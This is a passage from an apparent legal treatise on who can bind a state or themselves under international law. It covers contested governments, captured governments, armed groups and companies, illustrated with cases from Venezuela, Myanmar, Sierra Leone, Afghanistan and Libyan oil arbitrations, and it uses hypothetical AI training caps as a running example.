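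Turkey later sought the consent of the people who held the coast. OSW, a Polish research institute, reported that the head of Turkish intelligence met Haftar in Benghazi in August 2025, and that Turkey wanted the eastern parliament to ratify the memorandum. The House decided to set up a technical committee to re-examine the memorandum, according to *Corridors of Power* (2025), a study from the Turkish state broadcaster's TRT World Research Centre. But the dispute was still open at the start of 2026. *Libyan parliament speaker claims maritime deal with Turkey invalid* (2025), in FDD's Long War Journal, reported that Saleh still called the deal non-binding in mid-December, though he was willing to renegotiate it.

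#### Venezuela's return to the American Convention

President Hugo Chávez's government, which plainly controlled the country, gave notice in September 2012 that Venezuela was leaving the American Convention on Human Rights. The withdrawal took effect in September 2013. The later dispute was mainly about whether an opposition without such control could undo it.

In May 2018 Maduro, Chávez's successor, claimed victory in an election that the Organization of American States (OAS) considered illegitimate. In January 2019 the opposition-controlled National Assembly named its president, Juan Guaidó, interim president of the country. In April the OAS accepted an ambassador appointed by the Assembly, although seven member states opposed this. On 31 July Guaidó deposited a new ratification of the convention with the OAS, backdated to the day the withdrawal took effect. No member state objected to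 the deposit.

Twelve municipal police officers who alleged abuses in detention between 2016 and 2018 could bring their case before the Inter-American Court of Human Rights only if this ratification was valid. Maduro's government argued that Guaidó had no power to represent Venezuela, so his act had no effect under Article 8 of the Vienna Convention unless the state later confirmed it. In *Caso Chirinos Salamanca y otros vs. Venezuela* (2025), the judges unanimously ruled against the government. They held that Guaidó could conclude treaties with the states that recognised him, including multilateral ones, especially treaties held by an organisation that had accredited his representatives. They also accepted the backdating and concluded that the American Convention on Human Rights had bound Venezuela without interruption since 1977.

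In its reasoning on the ratification, the Inter-American Court did not discuss who controlled Venezuelan territory. Taft had used recognition as evidence that a government governs, and Guaidó would have failed his test because Maduro was running the country. The Court, however, treated recognition as enough to give Guaidó authority. The best defence of the judgment is that OAS members had debated the matter and decided it collectively, and that the Court applied their decision to a treaty within the same organisation. It is much less clear that a court outside the region should follow the judgment, or that a majority of an organisation's members may choose another member's government.

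Some outside lawyers had proposed reaching the same result differently, by having the Court declare the 2012 withdrawal itself invalid because Venezuelan democracy was already deteriorating. The victims' own lawyers were wary of this. They pointed out in *The Jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights over Venezuela* (Briceño, Dávila and colleagues) that the Court had set out the relevant criteria only in 2020, and that states could no longer leave freely if judges reviewed their withdrawals. The Court criticised the conditions of the withdrawal at length, but based its decision on Guaidó's ratification.

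His interim presidency had ended by then. On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Maduro in Caracas, and Delcy Rodríguez, his vice-president, became acting president. The United States announced that it had recognised her as head of state since March, according to Perfil's *El gobierno de Trump pidió que la Justicia de EE.UU. otorgue inmunidad* (2026).

Infobae's *La CIDH recordó al Gobierno venezolano su obligación* (2026) reported in October that Rodríguez's government had asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to visit. The invitation is hard to reconcile with Maduro's position that Venezuela had left the whole system. It does not prove that Venezuela accepts the convention, however, because the Commission also monitors OAS members that never joined it. If Rodríguez's government clearly confirmed the 2019 ratification, even Article 8 would no longer be an obstacle to it.

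#### Myanmar's declaration to the International Criminal Court

Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, three months after a general election. That April, leaders of the deposed government and politicians who had won seats formed the National Unity Government. Its acting president filed a declaration on 17 July accepting the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over crimes committed in Myanmar since 1 July 2002, according to Debevoise & Plimpton (2021), a law firm that urged the Court's prosecutor to accept the new government's authority.

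Article 12(3) of the International Criminal Court's statute allows a state to accept the Court's jurisdiction without joining the statute. Wilde (2022), in *Can the National Unity Government (NUG) of Myanmar Represent that State*, explained that the effect of the National Unity Government's declaration under this article depended on whether that government could act for Myanmar for this purpose. Palestine has also used this procedure, but the main difficulty in its case was whether it was a state, and nobody doubts that Myanmar is one.

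In a longer legal opinion, Wilde (2022) concluded that the Court must accept the declaration. He argued partly that the UN General Assembly had implicitly recognised the National Unity Government by accrediting its representative. This argument is weaker than it sounds because, as ASIL Insights (2022) explains, the Assembly's Credentials Committee received competing papers from the two sides and deferred its decision, which left the existing ambassador in place. He was loyal to the National Unity Government, but the government deposed in the coup had appointed him. Meanwhile, the military's representatives appeared for Myanmar at the International Court of Justice in a case about the Rohingya minority, so rival authorities were representing the same state in two UN organs.

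The control test does not clearly favour the military either. The military holds the capital, but it faces armed resistance and a rival that claims to be the government, so it may not meet Taft's standard. Hobhouse's allowance for constitutional governments that have lost control helps the National Unity Government more. But the military also claims a constitutional basis. According to a UN Human Rights Council conference paper, the coup leaders cited a provision that transfers power to the commander-in-chief. Hobhouse's allowance also helps the National Unity Government less the longer it goes without control.

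The International Criminal Court confirmed on 9 February 2022 that it had received the declaration (Fortify Rights, 2022). As of October 2026, it does not appear to have ruled on whether the declaration is valid. It has been able to avoid the question partly because it already has jurisdiction over crimes against the Rohingya that took place partly in Bangladesh, which has joined the court's statute.

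#### Consent at someone else's expense

Guaidó and Myanmar's National Unity Government both accepted obligations that would fall mostly on their opponents. Guaidó's ratification allowed victims to bring claims over conduct for which Maduro's officials were mainly responsible, and the National Unity Government's declaration exposed the generals to prosecution. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on recognition alone, because a government's signature is poor evidence that the state will comply if the government gives up nothing by consenting.

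The point is weaker for Myanmar because the declaration goes back to 2002, so it covers the years when the deposed civilian leaders were in office. It would also cover crimes by forces fighting the military. Neither signatory needed control of the country for its consent to have legal effect, but they would need it to carry out the resulting orders, for example to arrest a general or reform a prison.

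### When someone else directs the government

Other states know when rival governments are in dispute, but a captive government may look normal. Its ministers hold office lawfully and other states recognise them, but someone else decides what they do. Four articles of the Vienna Convention deal with consent that a state has given improperly, but they cover only some of these cases.

| Article | What must have produced the consent or treaty | Who must have done it | Effect |
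|---|---|---|---|
| 49, fraud | Deception | Another negotiating state | The deceived state may invoke the fraud to invalidate its consent |
| 50, corruption | Bribery of the state's representative | Another negotiating state, directly or indirectly | The state may invoke the corruption to invalidate its consent |
| 51, coercion of a representative | Acts or threats directed against that person | The text does not specify | The consent has no legal effect |
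| 52, coercion of a state | A threat or use of force that violates the principles of the UN Charter | Normally a state, because the Charter's ban on force applies between states | The treaty is void |

The rule on losing the right to object, which counted against Somalia, applies to fraud and corruption but not to coercion. If it covered coercion, a government still under threat might validate the treaty by continuing to obey it.

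The standard example of coercion is the German pressure on Emil Hácha, president of what remained of Czechoslovakia in March 1939. Hácha travelled to Berlin to see Hitler, who told him that German troops would enter Czechoslovakia within hours. Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha collapsed, and Hitler's doctor revived him with an injection. Shortly before four in the morning, Hácha signed a declaration placing the fate of the Czech people in Hitler's hands. Germany then announced a protectorate over Bohemia and Moravia.

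As head of state, Hácha had the formal authority to sign. The convention does not apply to events that old, but under the present rules the declaration would be invalid on two grounds: the coercion of the elderly Hácha himself (Article 51) and the threat to invade his country and bomb its capital (Article 52).

Most pressure on governments does not involve force. At the conference that adopted the Vienna Convention, a group of states wanted Article 52 to cover economic and political pressure too. They settled for a separate declaration condemning it, so a government that signs because it fears sanctions or losing a loan has usually given valid consent.

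Venezuela in 2026 is difficult to classify. Semana's *Delcy Rodríguez recibe a Human Rights Watch en Venezuela* (2026) described Rodríguez as governing under strong American pressure after the operation that removed her predecessor. But she is not obviously a mouthpiece for the United States. *Venezuela's acting president labels ICJ Essequibo case an 'absurdity'* (Gamba Fadul, 2026) reported that she went to The Hague in May to defend Venezuela's claim to the Essequibo region, which Guyana governs, and repeated the position of earlier Venezuelan governments.

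A later Venezuelan government could invoke Article 52 to escape a treaty from this period. It would have to show that the American operation, or a threat to repeat it, violated the Charter and procured the treaty. General evidence of American influence would not be enough.

If one state directs another, the rules on state responsibility may help the other parties even when the treaty is valid. Under Article 17 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state that knowingly directs and controls another in committing a wrong is itself responsible, but only if the act would also be wrongful for the controlling state. A patron may therefore escape responsibility under Article 17 if its captive government breaches a treaty that the patron never joined. Article 18, on coercion, does not have this limit.

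### Capture from inside

These rules are least useful when a government's own insiders capture it. Suppose the head of the security service controls a president. If he threatens the president with a gun, Article 51 applies, because it does not require the threat to come from a foreign state. But if he has chosen the president's advisers, pays the president's allies and decides who may enter the office, the president will probably sign whatever the security chief wants without being threatened. That consent is valid, because no other state has committed fraud or bribery and no one has used force across a border.

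The same applies if a domestic company bribes the foreign minister to sign. Article 50 does not cover the bribe unless another negotiating state was behind it, and Article 42 allows challenges to a state's consent only on grounds found in the convention. The state therefore remains bound, even if the minister goes to prison under domestic law.

Contract rules have given states somewhat more protection. Although Taft held that Tinoco had headed a real government, he rejected the Royal Bank's claim. According to the summary in Probe International's *Great Britain v. Costa Rica* (1988), the bank's transactions were "full of irregularities". Taft held that the bank had to prove it had supplied money for legitimate government use, and it could not. A ruler with authority to represent the state may therefore be unable to bind it to a loan for his private benefit, at least if the lender should have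 known the loan's purpose. Articles 49 to 52 contain no equivalent protection against a treaty that serves only the people who control the government.

This gap is reasonable because almost every government depends on someone, such as its generals, donors or ruling party, and foreign states cannot reliably tell when dependence has become capture. If capture from inside invalidated treaties, each new government could claim that its predecessor had been captured, so no one could safely make a long-term agreement with a state whose politics might change.

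The other parties face a different risk. A minister who takes orders from the owner of the country's leading AI laboratory can validly bind the state to a cap on training runs, leaving the other states in a treaty with a government that does not intend to inspect the laboratory.

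## Can armed groups make binding agreements?

Unlike a collapsed state, which has legal standing but little control, an armed group may run the police, courts and checkpoints in a province while no state accepts that it has the standing to make treaties. Such a group can probably make binding agreements about how it fights and how it treats people in its power. Lawyers dispute whether it can make any other kind of binding agreement under international law, and two bodies set up with the UN's help reached opposite conclusions within a year of each other.

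### Special agreements in civil wars

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians, mainly govern wars between states. Article 3, called common Article 3 because it appears in all four, covers wars within a state. It requires each party to the conflict, including rebels, to treat humanely anyone who is not fighting, and it forbids murder, torture and hostage-taking. *Non-international armed conflict*, a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines a group as a party if it has organised forces under some command structure and can sustain military operations. The group does not need to control territory under common Article 3, but it does under Additional Protocol II, a 1977 treaty that develops these rules.

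Common Article 3 also urges the parties to bring other provisions of the conventions into force between them through "special agreements". In November 1990, for example, the Sri Lankan government and the Tamil Tigers agreed on a protected zone around the hospital in Jaffna. In May 1992 the warring sides in Bosnia made an agreement on the law of war and expressly called it a special agreement, which parties rarely do.

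The article ends with a clause stating that applying it does not affect the parties' legal status. Without this clause, a government that negotiated with rebels over a hospital might seem to concede that they were more than criminals. The drafters particularly wanted to stop rebels from claiming the privileges of a foreign army, such as prisoner-of-war status. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Legal Status of the Parties to the Conflict* also applies the clause to the signing of special agreements. A rebel who fully complies with such an agreement can still be imprisoned for rebellion.

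The clause does not settle whether special agreements are binding, or under which law. In *Special agreements as a means of enhancing compliance with IHL* (international humanitarian law, the law of war), Heffes and Kotlik (2015) concluded that international law governs these agreements. One reason to agree is that if domestic law governed them, the government could release itself from its promise by passing a statute.

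### The Lomé amnesty

The Revolutionary United Front (RUF) began a rebellion in Sierra Leone in 1991 and became notorious for cutting off civilians' limbs. On 7 July 1999, it signed a peace agreement with the government in Lomé, Togo. Article IX pardoned the RUF's leader, Foday Sankoh, and promised that members of the warring forces would face no official or judicial action for what they had done in pursuit of their aims. The RUF soon resumed its attacks and abducted more than 500 UN peacekeepers. President Kabbah then asked the UN for a court to try the RUF's leaders. A treaty between the UN and Sierra Leone created one in January 2002, and its statute provided that an amnesty would not bar prosecution for international crimes.

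Morris Kallon, an RUF commander, and Brima Bazzy Kamara, a member of a military junta allied with the RUF, argued that the amnesty in the Lomé agreement protected them. Their lawyers, and those of other accused men who joined the argument, said Lomé was an international agreement because six states and several international organisations had signed it alongside the two sides. They also argued that the RUF was a de facto authority with some international standing, and pointed out that Sierra Leone's parliament had ratified the agreement under the clause of the constitution that covers treaties.

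In *Kallon and Kamara* (2004), the Special Court for Sierra Leone rejected all of these arguments. It held that the foreign signatories were only "moral guarantors" who had taken on no legal obligation, so their signatures could not make a domestic settlement international. The judges disagreed with the jurist Pieter Kooijmans, who had written about a 1994 accord between Angola's government and the UNITA rebels. He thought that when a UN representative co-signs a settlement, the rebels must be assumed to have committed themselves to the UN as well. The Security Council had later imposed sanctions on UNITA for breaking the accord, but the judges replied that its power to do so came from the UN Charter, not from the accord. Nor did the vote in parliament make the settlement a treaty, because that depends on international law, whatever a state calls the agreement.

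The judges accepted that common Article 3 bound the RUF, but they thought it did so as customary law, which binds insurgents without giving them the capacity to join the Geneva Conventions. They also refused to infer from the RUF's organisation that it could make treaties. A group's organisation helps to show whether an armed conflict exists, which is a question of fact, but the capacity to make treaties is a question of law. Nothing showed that any other state had recognised the RUF as an entity with which it could have legal relations, and Sierra Leone's government had treated it as a faction within the country.

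The Lomé Agreement could therefore bind the two sides under Sierra Leone's own law, but it created no obligation in international law. The trials went ahead, and the Court later convicted both men.

The amnesty would probably have failed even if Lomé had been a treaty. The judges also held that one state's amnesty cannot take away the power of other states and international courts to prosecute such crimes, and that they had to apply their own statute in any case. Their reasoning on capacity is less convincing when applied to special agreements. They quoted the sentence that urges governments and rebels to make these agreements, but did not explain which law would make them binding if rebels lack capacity under international law.

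### The Darfur Commission's answer

Ten months later, the International Commission of Inquiry on Darfur took the opposite view. The UN had set it up to investigate atrocities in western Sudan, where two rebel groups, the Sudan Liberation Movement/Army (SLM/A) and the Justice and Equality Movement (JEM), had signed ceasefire and humanitarian agreements with the government. The Commission stated that insurgents who reach a certain threshold of organisation, stability and effective control of territory have international legal personality, and that customary rules on civil war therefore bind them (UN Security Council, 2005). It added that customary law gave the SLM/A and JEM the power to make binding international agreements, and that they had used it.

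If the Commission was right, a rebel group that broke the ceasefire violated international law. The Commission also thought that a non-state entity might have to compensate the victims of serious violations. Agreements with rebels could also raise the standard of conduct. Sudan had not joined the two Additional Protocols of 1977, but in April 2004 it and two rebel groups agreed to run humanitarian aid in line with them. The Commission took this to mean that all three accepted at least the protocols' general principles.

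The Commission gave little argument for its claim that the rebels had the power to make agreements. It pointed to the agreements they had signed, but a signature does not show that international law governs the text, a point the judges in Sierra Leone had denied. Its findings also fit its test badly. It learned little about which areas the SLM/A controlled, and noted that these were not fixed because the group operated as a mobile guerrilla force. JEM split in May 2004, and the National Movement for Reform and Development emerged afterward. In June the new group announced that it was not a party to the April ceasefire and would fight the government, and in December it signed two protocols of its own. If capacity to make agreements depends on control, the capacity of these groups might have changed from month to month.

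But the two bodies considered different kinds of promises. Lomé dealt with pardons and a share of political power, which a state normally settles under its own law. The Darfur agreements dealt with ceasefires, the protection of civilians and access for aid, which are much closer to the subject of common Article 3. The most defensible position is that armed groups have the legal capacity to make humanitarian agreements and few others. This explains how special agreements can be binding without every rebel movement being treated as a state. It also fits a textbook passage, quoted by the judges in Sierra Leone, that describes legal personality as relative and varying with the circumstances.

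### Colombia's peace agreement

The Colombian government and the FARC, a guerrilla army that had fought it since the 1960s, tried to make an entire peace settlement binding under humanitarian law. They labelled their final agreement of 24 November 2016 a special agreement under common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions and deposited it with the Swiss government in Bern. The FARC wanted a text that a later president could not simply undo.

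Much of the agreement concerned land reform, elections and drug crops, which have little to do with the Geneva Conventions. The Red Cross committee accepts in its commentary on common Article 3 that relevant provisions of a peace agreement may count as special agreements. On that reading, the clauses on missing persons would qualify but those on land reform would not. The committee updated the commentary in 2025, but *If it ain't broke, don't fix it* (Fortin, 2026) says the changes mainly concerned coalitions, support from one party to another, and gender and marginalised groups.

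Calling the agreement a "special agreement" had less effect than the negotiators had hoped. A constitutional amendment of July 2016 would have given it constitutional rank on that basis. Voters narrowly rejected the first version that October. Congress approved a revised version, and in 2017 it replaced the provision on constitutional rank with a duty on state bodies to carry out the agreement in good faith for three presidential terms. The FARC's protection therefore comes mainly from Colombian law. The group disarmed in 2017 and became a political party, so the armed group whose capacity to make binding agreements had been in question no longer existed.

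### What the United States signed with the Taliban

The United States wanted a promise from the Taliban, who controlled much of Afghanistan, without accepting that they were entitled to govern it. The two sides signed an agreement in Doha on 29 February 2020. ReliefWeb's *Agreement for Bringing Peace to Afghanistan* (2020) uses the Taliban's name for themselves, the Islamic Emirate of Afghanistan, followed by "which is not recognized by the United States as a state", in its title and throughout its text.

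The formula slightly misses the point, because the dispute was over who governed Afghanistan, not whether it was a state. The United States addressed this in a separate text with the Afghan government on the same day, the *Joint Declaration between the Islamic Republic of Afghanistan and the United States* (2020), which is listed in the PA-X database of peace agreements. Its opening, as quoted by Business Recorder, describes the Islamic Republic as a member of the United Nations that the United States recognises as a sovereign state.

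In the Doha agreement, the Taliban promised to prevent al-Qaeda and others from using Afghan soil against the United States and its allies. This promise applied only in areas under Taliban control until a new Afghan government was formed. The United States promised that all foreign forces would leave within fourteen months.

The agreement also provided for the release of up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners, and up to 1,000 from the other side, by 10 March 2020. The Afghan government, which held the 5,000, had not signed. The text did not specify who would free them and committed the United States only to work on a plan with "all relevant sides". In its declaration with Washington, the Afghan government had agreed only to discuss whether large releases were feasible. President Ashraf Ghani said the next day that his government had made no commitment to free 5,000 people. He was right in law, because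 even a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent. But Ghani depended on American troops and money, and by September his government had released nearly all of the prisoners.

It is doubtful whether the Doha agreement is binding under international law. It has no clause on governing law or settling disputes, and most of it falls outside the humanitarian subjects of a special agreement. In *Letter dated 6 March 2020 from the Permanent Representative*, the American ambassador to the UN, Craft (2020), asked for the agreement to be circulated as a Security Council document. Circulating the text made it public, but that is not the same as registering it as a treaty, which Kenya and Turkey did with their memoranda. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (2021), a mediation organisation, said such dealings give armed groups a "de facto grey zone status" between states and ordinary rebels.

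In August 2021 the Taliban took Kabul and gained control of nearly all the territory covered by their promise in the Doha agreement. Because they had become the government, the state also became responsible for their movement's conduct during the war. Less than a year later, an American drone killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, at a house in Kabul, and the United States and the Taliban accused each other of violating the agreement. His presence in the capital is hard to explain by a lack of Taliban control.

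### Geneva Call's deeds of commitment

Armed groups cannot join the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because it is open only to states. Geneva Call, a Swiss non-governmental organisation founded in 2000, offers them a "deed of commitment" instead. The group promises to give up these mines entirely and to let monitors check. Geneva Call and the government of the canton of Geneva also sign the deed, and the cantonal government keeps it. The deed repeats the rule that signing does not change the group's legal status. The deed is hard to call a treaty, since neither Geneva Call nor the canton is acting for a state, but it gives outsiders a clear promise against which to judge the group.

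More than fifty groups had signed the mine deed by about 2020, and fewer had signed later deeds on children and sexual violence. Geneva Call reports that signatories have largely complied with the mine ban. In one of the clearest results, the Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, signed in 2005 and had destroyed more than 20,000 stockpiled mines by early 2019.

These figures cannot show how far signing changes behaviour, because groups choose whether to sign. A group that seldom uses mines, wants foreign approval and has firm command over its fighters gives up little by signing, and would probably have a good record anyway. The FARC, which relied heavily on mines, never signed. Roughly a third of the signatories were Somali factions, many of which later dissolved or merged, so the total includes groups that could no longer keep or break the commitment. Governments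 at war with a signatory may also refuse access to monitors. A better test would compare the change in each group's mine use after it signed with the change over the same period in similar groups that did not sign.

### How far control can replace legal standing

Control is the main reason anyone negotiates with an armed group. Control and organisation also help bring the group under the law of war, whether or not it consents. Control probably gives the group some capacity to make humanitarian agreements, but it does not allow the group to join treaties reserved for states or to consent on behalf of the state it is fighting.

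An armed group's capacity to make binding agreements is also less durable than a state's if it depends on control. Somalia remained bound by its agreements when it had no government, but when an armed group breaks up, there may be no party left for its agreements to bind.

If the rebels who seized the province with the data centre promised foreign governments not to train a model above the cap, their promise might have more practical value than the government's, because they control the machines. But a cap on AI training is not a humanitarian rule of war, so common Article 3 would not help make the promise binding. The foreign governments would probably have to settle for something like the Doha agreement, with careful wording about recognition and no court to enforce it. If the rebels then lost the province, their promise would have no practical value. A company running the same data centre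 would lack even the rebels' limited claim to legal standing, because it holds no territory and is not a party to an armed conflict.

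## Can a company be a party to an international agreement?

A company cannot normally be a party to a treaty, but it can be a party to other cross-border agreements, and courts and arbitrators have enforced several of them. In those cases, the company's standing came from a contract, or from a charter or treaty in which states had allowed it to take part. Two oil disputes show the ordinary rule and how far one arbitrator stretched it.

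### An oil concession that was not a treaty

In 1933 Persia, now Iran, gave the Anglo-Persian Oil Company the right to extract its oil for sixty years. Iran nationalised the industry in 1951, and Britain, which owned most of the company's shares, sued Iran in the International Court of Justice. The judges read Iran's acceptance of the court's jurisdiction as covering only disputes about treaties Iran had accepted after September 1932. Britain therefore had to show that the 1933 agreement was a treaty.

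The British argument had some basis. Persia had cancelled the company's earlier concession in 1932, Britain had complained to the League of Nations, and the League's mediation had led to the new concession. Britain claimed that this concession was both a contract with the company and a treaty between the two governments.

The International Court of Justice rejected this claim in the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case* (1952) because Britain was not a party to the concession and the concession did not regulate relations between the two governments. Transnational Dispute Management's *Anglo-iranian Oil Co Case* records a vote of nine to five. The Court's British president, Sir Arnold McNair, voted with the majority.

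The company still had an arbitration clause in its concession, but Iran refused to arbitrate. The Court did not decide whether the nationalisation was lawful, and nobody had argued that the company could make a treaty in its own name. Lawyers still cite the judgment for the ordinary rule that an agreement between a state and a foreign company is a contract. The rule applied even though the agreement covered Iran's main industry and another government owned most of the company.

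### Texaco and the internationalised contract

A later arbitration gave oil companies more standing than this. Between 1955 and 1968, Libya made fourteen deeds of concession with two American companies, Texaco Overseas Petroleum and California Asiatic Oil, according to TransLex, an online collection of commercial law. Libya nationalised their interests in 1973 and 1974, after Muammar Gaddafi took power, and refused to arbitrate. The deeds allowed the president of the International Court of Justice to respond to such a refusal by appointing a sole arbitrator, according to Quimbee's *Texaco Overseas Petroleum Co. v. Libya*, and he appointed René-Jean Dupuy, a French law professor.

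The deeds' governing-law clause applied the principles that Libyan law shared with international law. Where they shared none, it applied general principles of law, meaning those found in most of the world's legal systems. Dupuy concluded in January 1977 that international law governed the deeds. He relied on the governing-law clause, on the arbitration clause, which took disputes away from Libyan courts, and on the nature of the deeds. They were long-term investments in Libya's development, and Libya had promised not to change their terms on its own.

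Lawyers call such a contract "internationalised", but Dupuy did not think it was a treaty. He held that the companies had a limited international capacity, which let them invoke their contractual rights against Libya under international law but gave them none of the other powers of a state. He ordered Libya to carry out the concessions. Libya did not, but later that year it settled by promising the companies oil worth $152 million.

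The main criticism of the award is that its reasoning is circular. People can choose the law that governs their contract only if some legal system already lets them choose. Dupuy held that international law let the parties choose here, but he inferred this largely from the contracts themselves. He could not point to a treaty or established custom that let a company and a state place themselves under international law just by agreeing to it. Two Brazilian firms can choose English law for a sale of coffee without becoming English companies. Similarly, a reference to general principles may determine which rules an arbitrator applies without changing the company's legal status.

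Other arbitrators handled the same clause differently. BP, which had also lost a Libyan concession, won an award in 1973, but the arbitrator, who applied general principles of law, would not order Libya to restore the concession. A third case ended in April 1977, and BIICL's *Libyan American Oil Company (LIAMCO) v The Libyan Arab Republic* lists its applicable law as the concessions themselves, Libyan law, international law and general principles. LIAMCO also received damages rather than its concession. A clause that three arbitrators read so differently is a weak basis for recognizing a new kind of international legal person.

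Dupuy also heard only one side, because Libya took no part in the hearings. He recognised a company's capacity to claim rights but had no reason to decide what a company might owe under international law, so the award is of limited help to anyone who wants to bind one.

Dupuy had a real problem to solve, because Libya could have released itself from the deeds by passing a statute if Libyan law alone had governed them. States have since dealt with this problem mainly through investment treaties, in which governments promise each other to treat foreign investors fairly and usually let an investor start an arbitration itself. A company can then enforce a treaty without being a party to it.

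### How companies have taken on commitments

Companies have made binding international commitments in several other ways, which differ mainly in how much they depend on a state.

| Example | Who signs | Which law applies | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch East India Company, from 1602 | The company, on behalf of the Dutch state | International law, where the company exercised public powers | Other states, against the Netherlands |
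| INTELSAT, 1971 | Governments sign a treaty, and a body chosen by each government signs an operating agreement | The two agreements and general principles of law | Arbitrators, and the organisation itself |
| Bangladesh factory safety accord, 2013 | Clothing brands and trade unions | The accord names no governing law | Arbitrators, then national courts |
| Seabed exploration contracts | A company and the International Seabed Authority, with a state as sponsor | The contract, the Authority's rules and the law of the sea convention | The Authority, an international court and the sponsoring state |

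#### A company with a state's powers

The Dutch parliament's charter of 1602 allowed the Dutch East India Company to build forts, keep soldiers and make agreements with rulers in Asia. More than three centuries later, those agreements became evidence in a dispute between the Netherlands and the United States over Palmas, a small island south of the Philippines. The United States claimed that Spain had ceded the island to it in 1898. The Netherlands based its claim on the authority it had exercised there, beginning with the company's agreements with local princes in 1677.

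Max Huber, the Swiss judge who arbitrated the case, awarded the island to the Netherlands in 1928. He held that when the company acquired or governed territory, international law treated its acts entirely as acts of the Dutch state. Some of its contracts were merely commercial, and he thought an arbitrator had to decide case by case which ones.

Huber did not regard the agreements with the princes as treaties. He considered such rulers outside the community of nations, a colonial assumption that few lawyers would defend today. He used the agreements as evidence that the Netherlands had governed the island.

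The award therefore shows that a state can act through a company and is then responsible for what the company does. Article 5 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles contains a modern version of this rule. If a state's law empowers a company to exercise governmental authority, for example by running a prison, the company's conduct in that role counts as the state's.

#### An operating agreement under a treaty

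INTELSAT, an intergovernmental organisation, ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Two 1971 agreements set out its permanent structure. Governments signed the first, a treaty that established the organisation. Each government then either signed the second, an operating agreement, or chose a telecommunications body, public or private, to sign it. The United States chose Comsat, a private company formed under an act of Congress in 1962. Comsat therefore signed the same agreement as other countries' state telephone administrations.

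The operating agreement placed duties directly on Comsat, which had to contribute capital roughly in proportion to its use of the satellites. Comsat also had a vote on the board. Arbitrators could settle legal disputes by applying the two agreements and generally accepted principles of law. The treaty left the relationship between a government and the body it had chosen to domestic law. A body that stopped paying could lose its rights in the organisation. If the organisation expelled it, the government had to take its place, choose another body or leave.

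Comsat could sign only because the United States had joined the treaty and chosen the company to sign, so this arrangement also depended on a state's consent. But Comsat had duties of its own, which other members could enforce without first suing the American government.

INTELSAT's members wanted to use its satellites, so the threat of losing access gave them a strong reason to pay. Many regulators lack this advantage. Exclusion is a much weaker threat to a company that would rather do what the agreement forbids. INTELSAT's satellite business passed to a private company in 2001.

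#### A contract between brands and unions

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of whom worked in its garment factories. Within weeks, international clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations and several Bangladeshi unions. More than 200 companies eventually joined. They promised to pay for independent inspections, to make their suppliers carry out repairs, and to offer those suppliers commercial terms that would let them afford the repairs.

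The accord was a contract with no state parties, but states had supplied the means of enforcing it. If a committee of brands and unions could not settle a dispute, either side could take it to arbitration, and national courts could then enforce the award under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty on foreign arbitral awards.

The two global federations used this procedure in 2016 against two brands, whose names remained confidential. They alleged that the brands had neither made their suppliers finish repairs on time nor helped to make the repairs affordable. In 2017 the tribunal, which sat in The Hague, ruled that the claims could proceed. Both brands then settled, so the tribunal never ruled on whether they had broken their promises. One brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories.

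Still, the settlements are good evidence that private bodies can make an international safety promise with legal consequences. The accord also affected factories that had not signed it, because brands had to stop buying from suppliers that refused to make repairs. The threat of losing orders worked because the factories needed the brands' business.

The accord could not override the state in which it operated. After litigation in Bangladeshi courts over whether its local office could continue operating, the accord handed its work there to a new local body in 2020. Brands and unions can bind each other by contract, but they cannot give their inspectors the right to enter a country.

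### When a state must answer for its companies

Most treaties that affect companies do so by placing a duty on the state. States are generally not responsible for private conduct, so such a treaty has to specify the extent of the state's responsibility.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty (1967) gives states unusually broad responsibility for private activities. Private bodies may operate in space, but the state must authorise and continuously supervise them, and it bears international responsibility for "national activities" there, including private ones. This was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which early in the negotiations on space law wanted only states to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted to allow private firms.

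On a common reading of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, a private company's activity in space counts as the state's own, so the state is in breach if the company does something the treaty forbids, even if the state supervised it carefully. Some lawyers read the article more narrowly, as holding a state responsible only when it fails to authorise and supervise properly. The treaty does not define "national activities" or specify which state must supervise a company that has its headquarters in one country and launches from another.

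Authorisation can fail in practice. In December 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission refused to let Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, launch four satellites because it thought they were too small to track reliably. Swarm launched them from India the next month anyway. The Commission found out too late to stop the launch. Swarm agreed to pay a $900,000 penalty, which served as a warning to other companies.

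Other treaties require only due diligence, meaning the state must make a serious effort to prevent harm by those under its jurisdiction. In a 2010 case about a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules and be vigilant in enforcing them, including against private operators. A state with a good law must therefore also carry out inspections, but if it inspects properly, it has fulfilled its duty even if a company evades the inspectors and causes damage.

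Due diligence is fairer to a government with limited control, but it gives other states less assurance. To prove a breach, they need evidence of the government's efforts, and the government holds much of that evidence. Under the common reading of Article VI, they only have to show what the company did.

### Seabed contracts and their sponsors

The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention combines a company's contract with a state's duty of due diligence. It treats the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, known as the Area, as the common heritage of humankind. The International Seabed Authority, an intergovernmental body, controls mining there. To mine in the Area, a company needs a contract with the Authority and sponsorship from a state that has joined the convention. The company must have that state's nationality or be effectively controlled by that state or its nationals.

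These contracts resemble the ones Dupuy described in that their standard terms place them under the convention, the Authority's rules and other compatible international law. But they have a much firmer basis, because states agreed in a treaty that companies could make such contracts and gave the companies access to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). States that have joined the convention must enforce the Chamber's decisions as they would those of their own highest courts. The Authority can also suspend or end the contract of a company that seriously violates it.

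Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, wanted to sponsor the company Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), but feared that sponsorship might make it liable for more damage than it could afford. It proposed that the Authority ask the Chamber what obligations and liability a sponsor has, and the Chamber answered in an advisory opinion on 1 February 2011.

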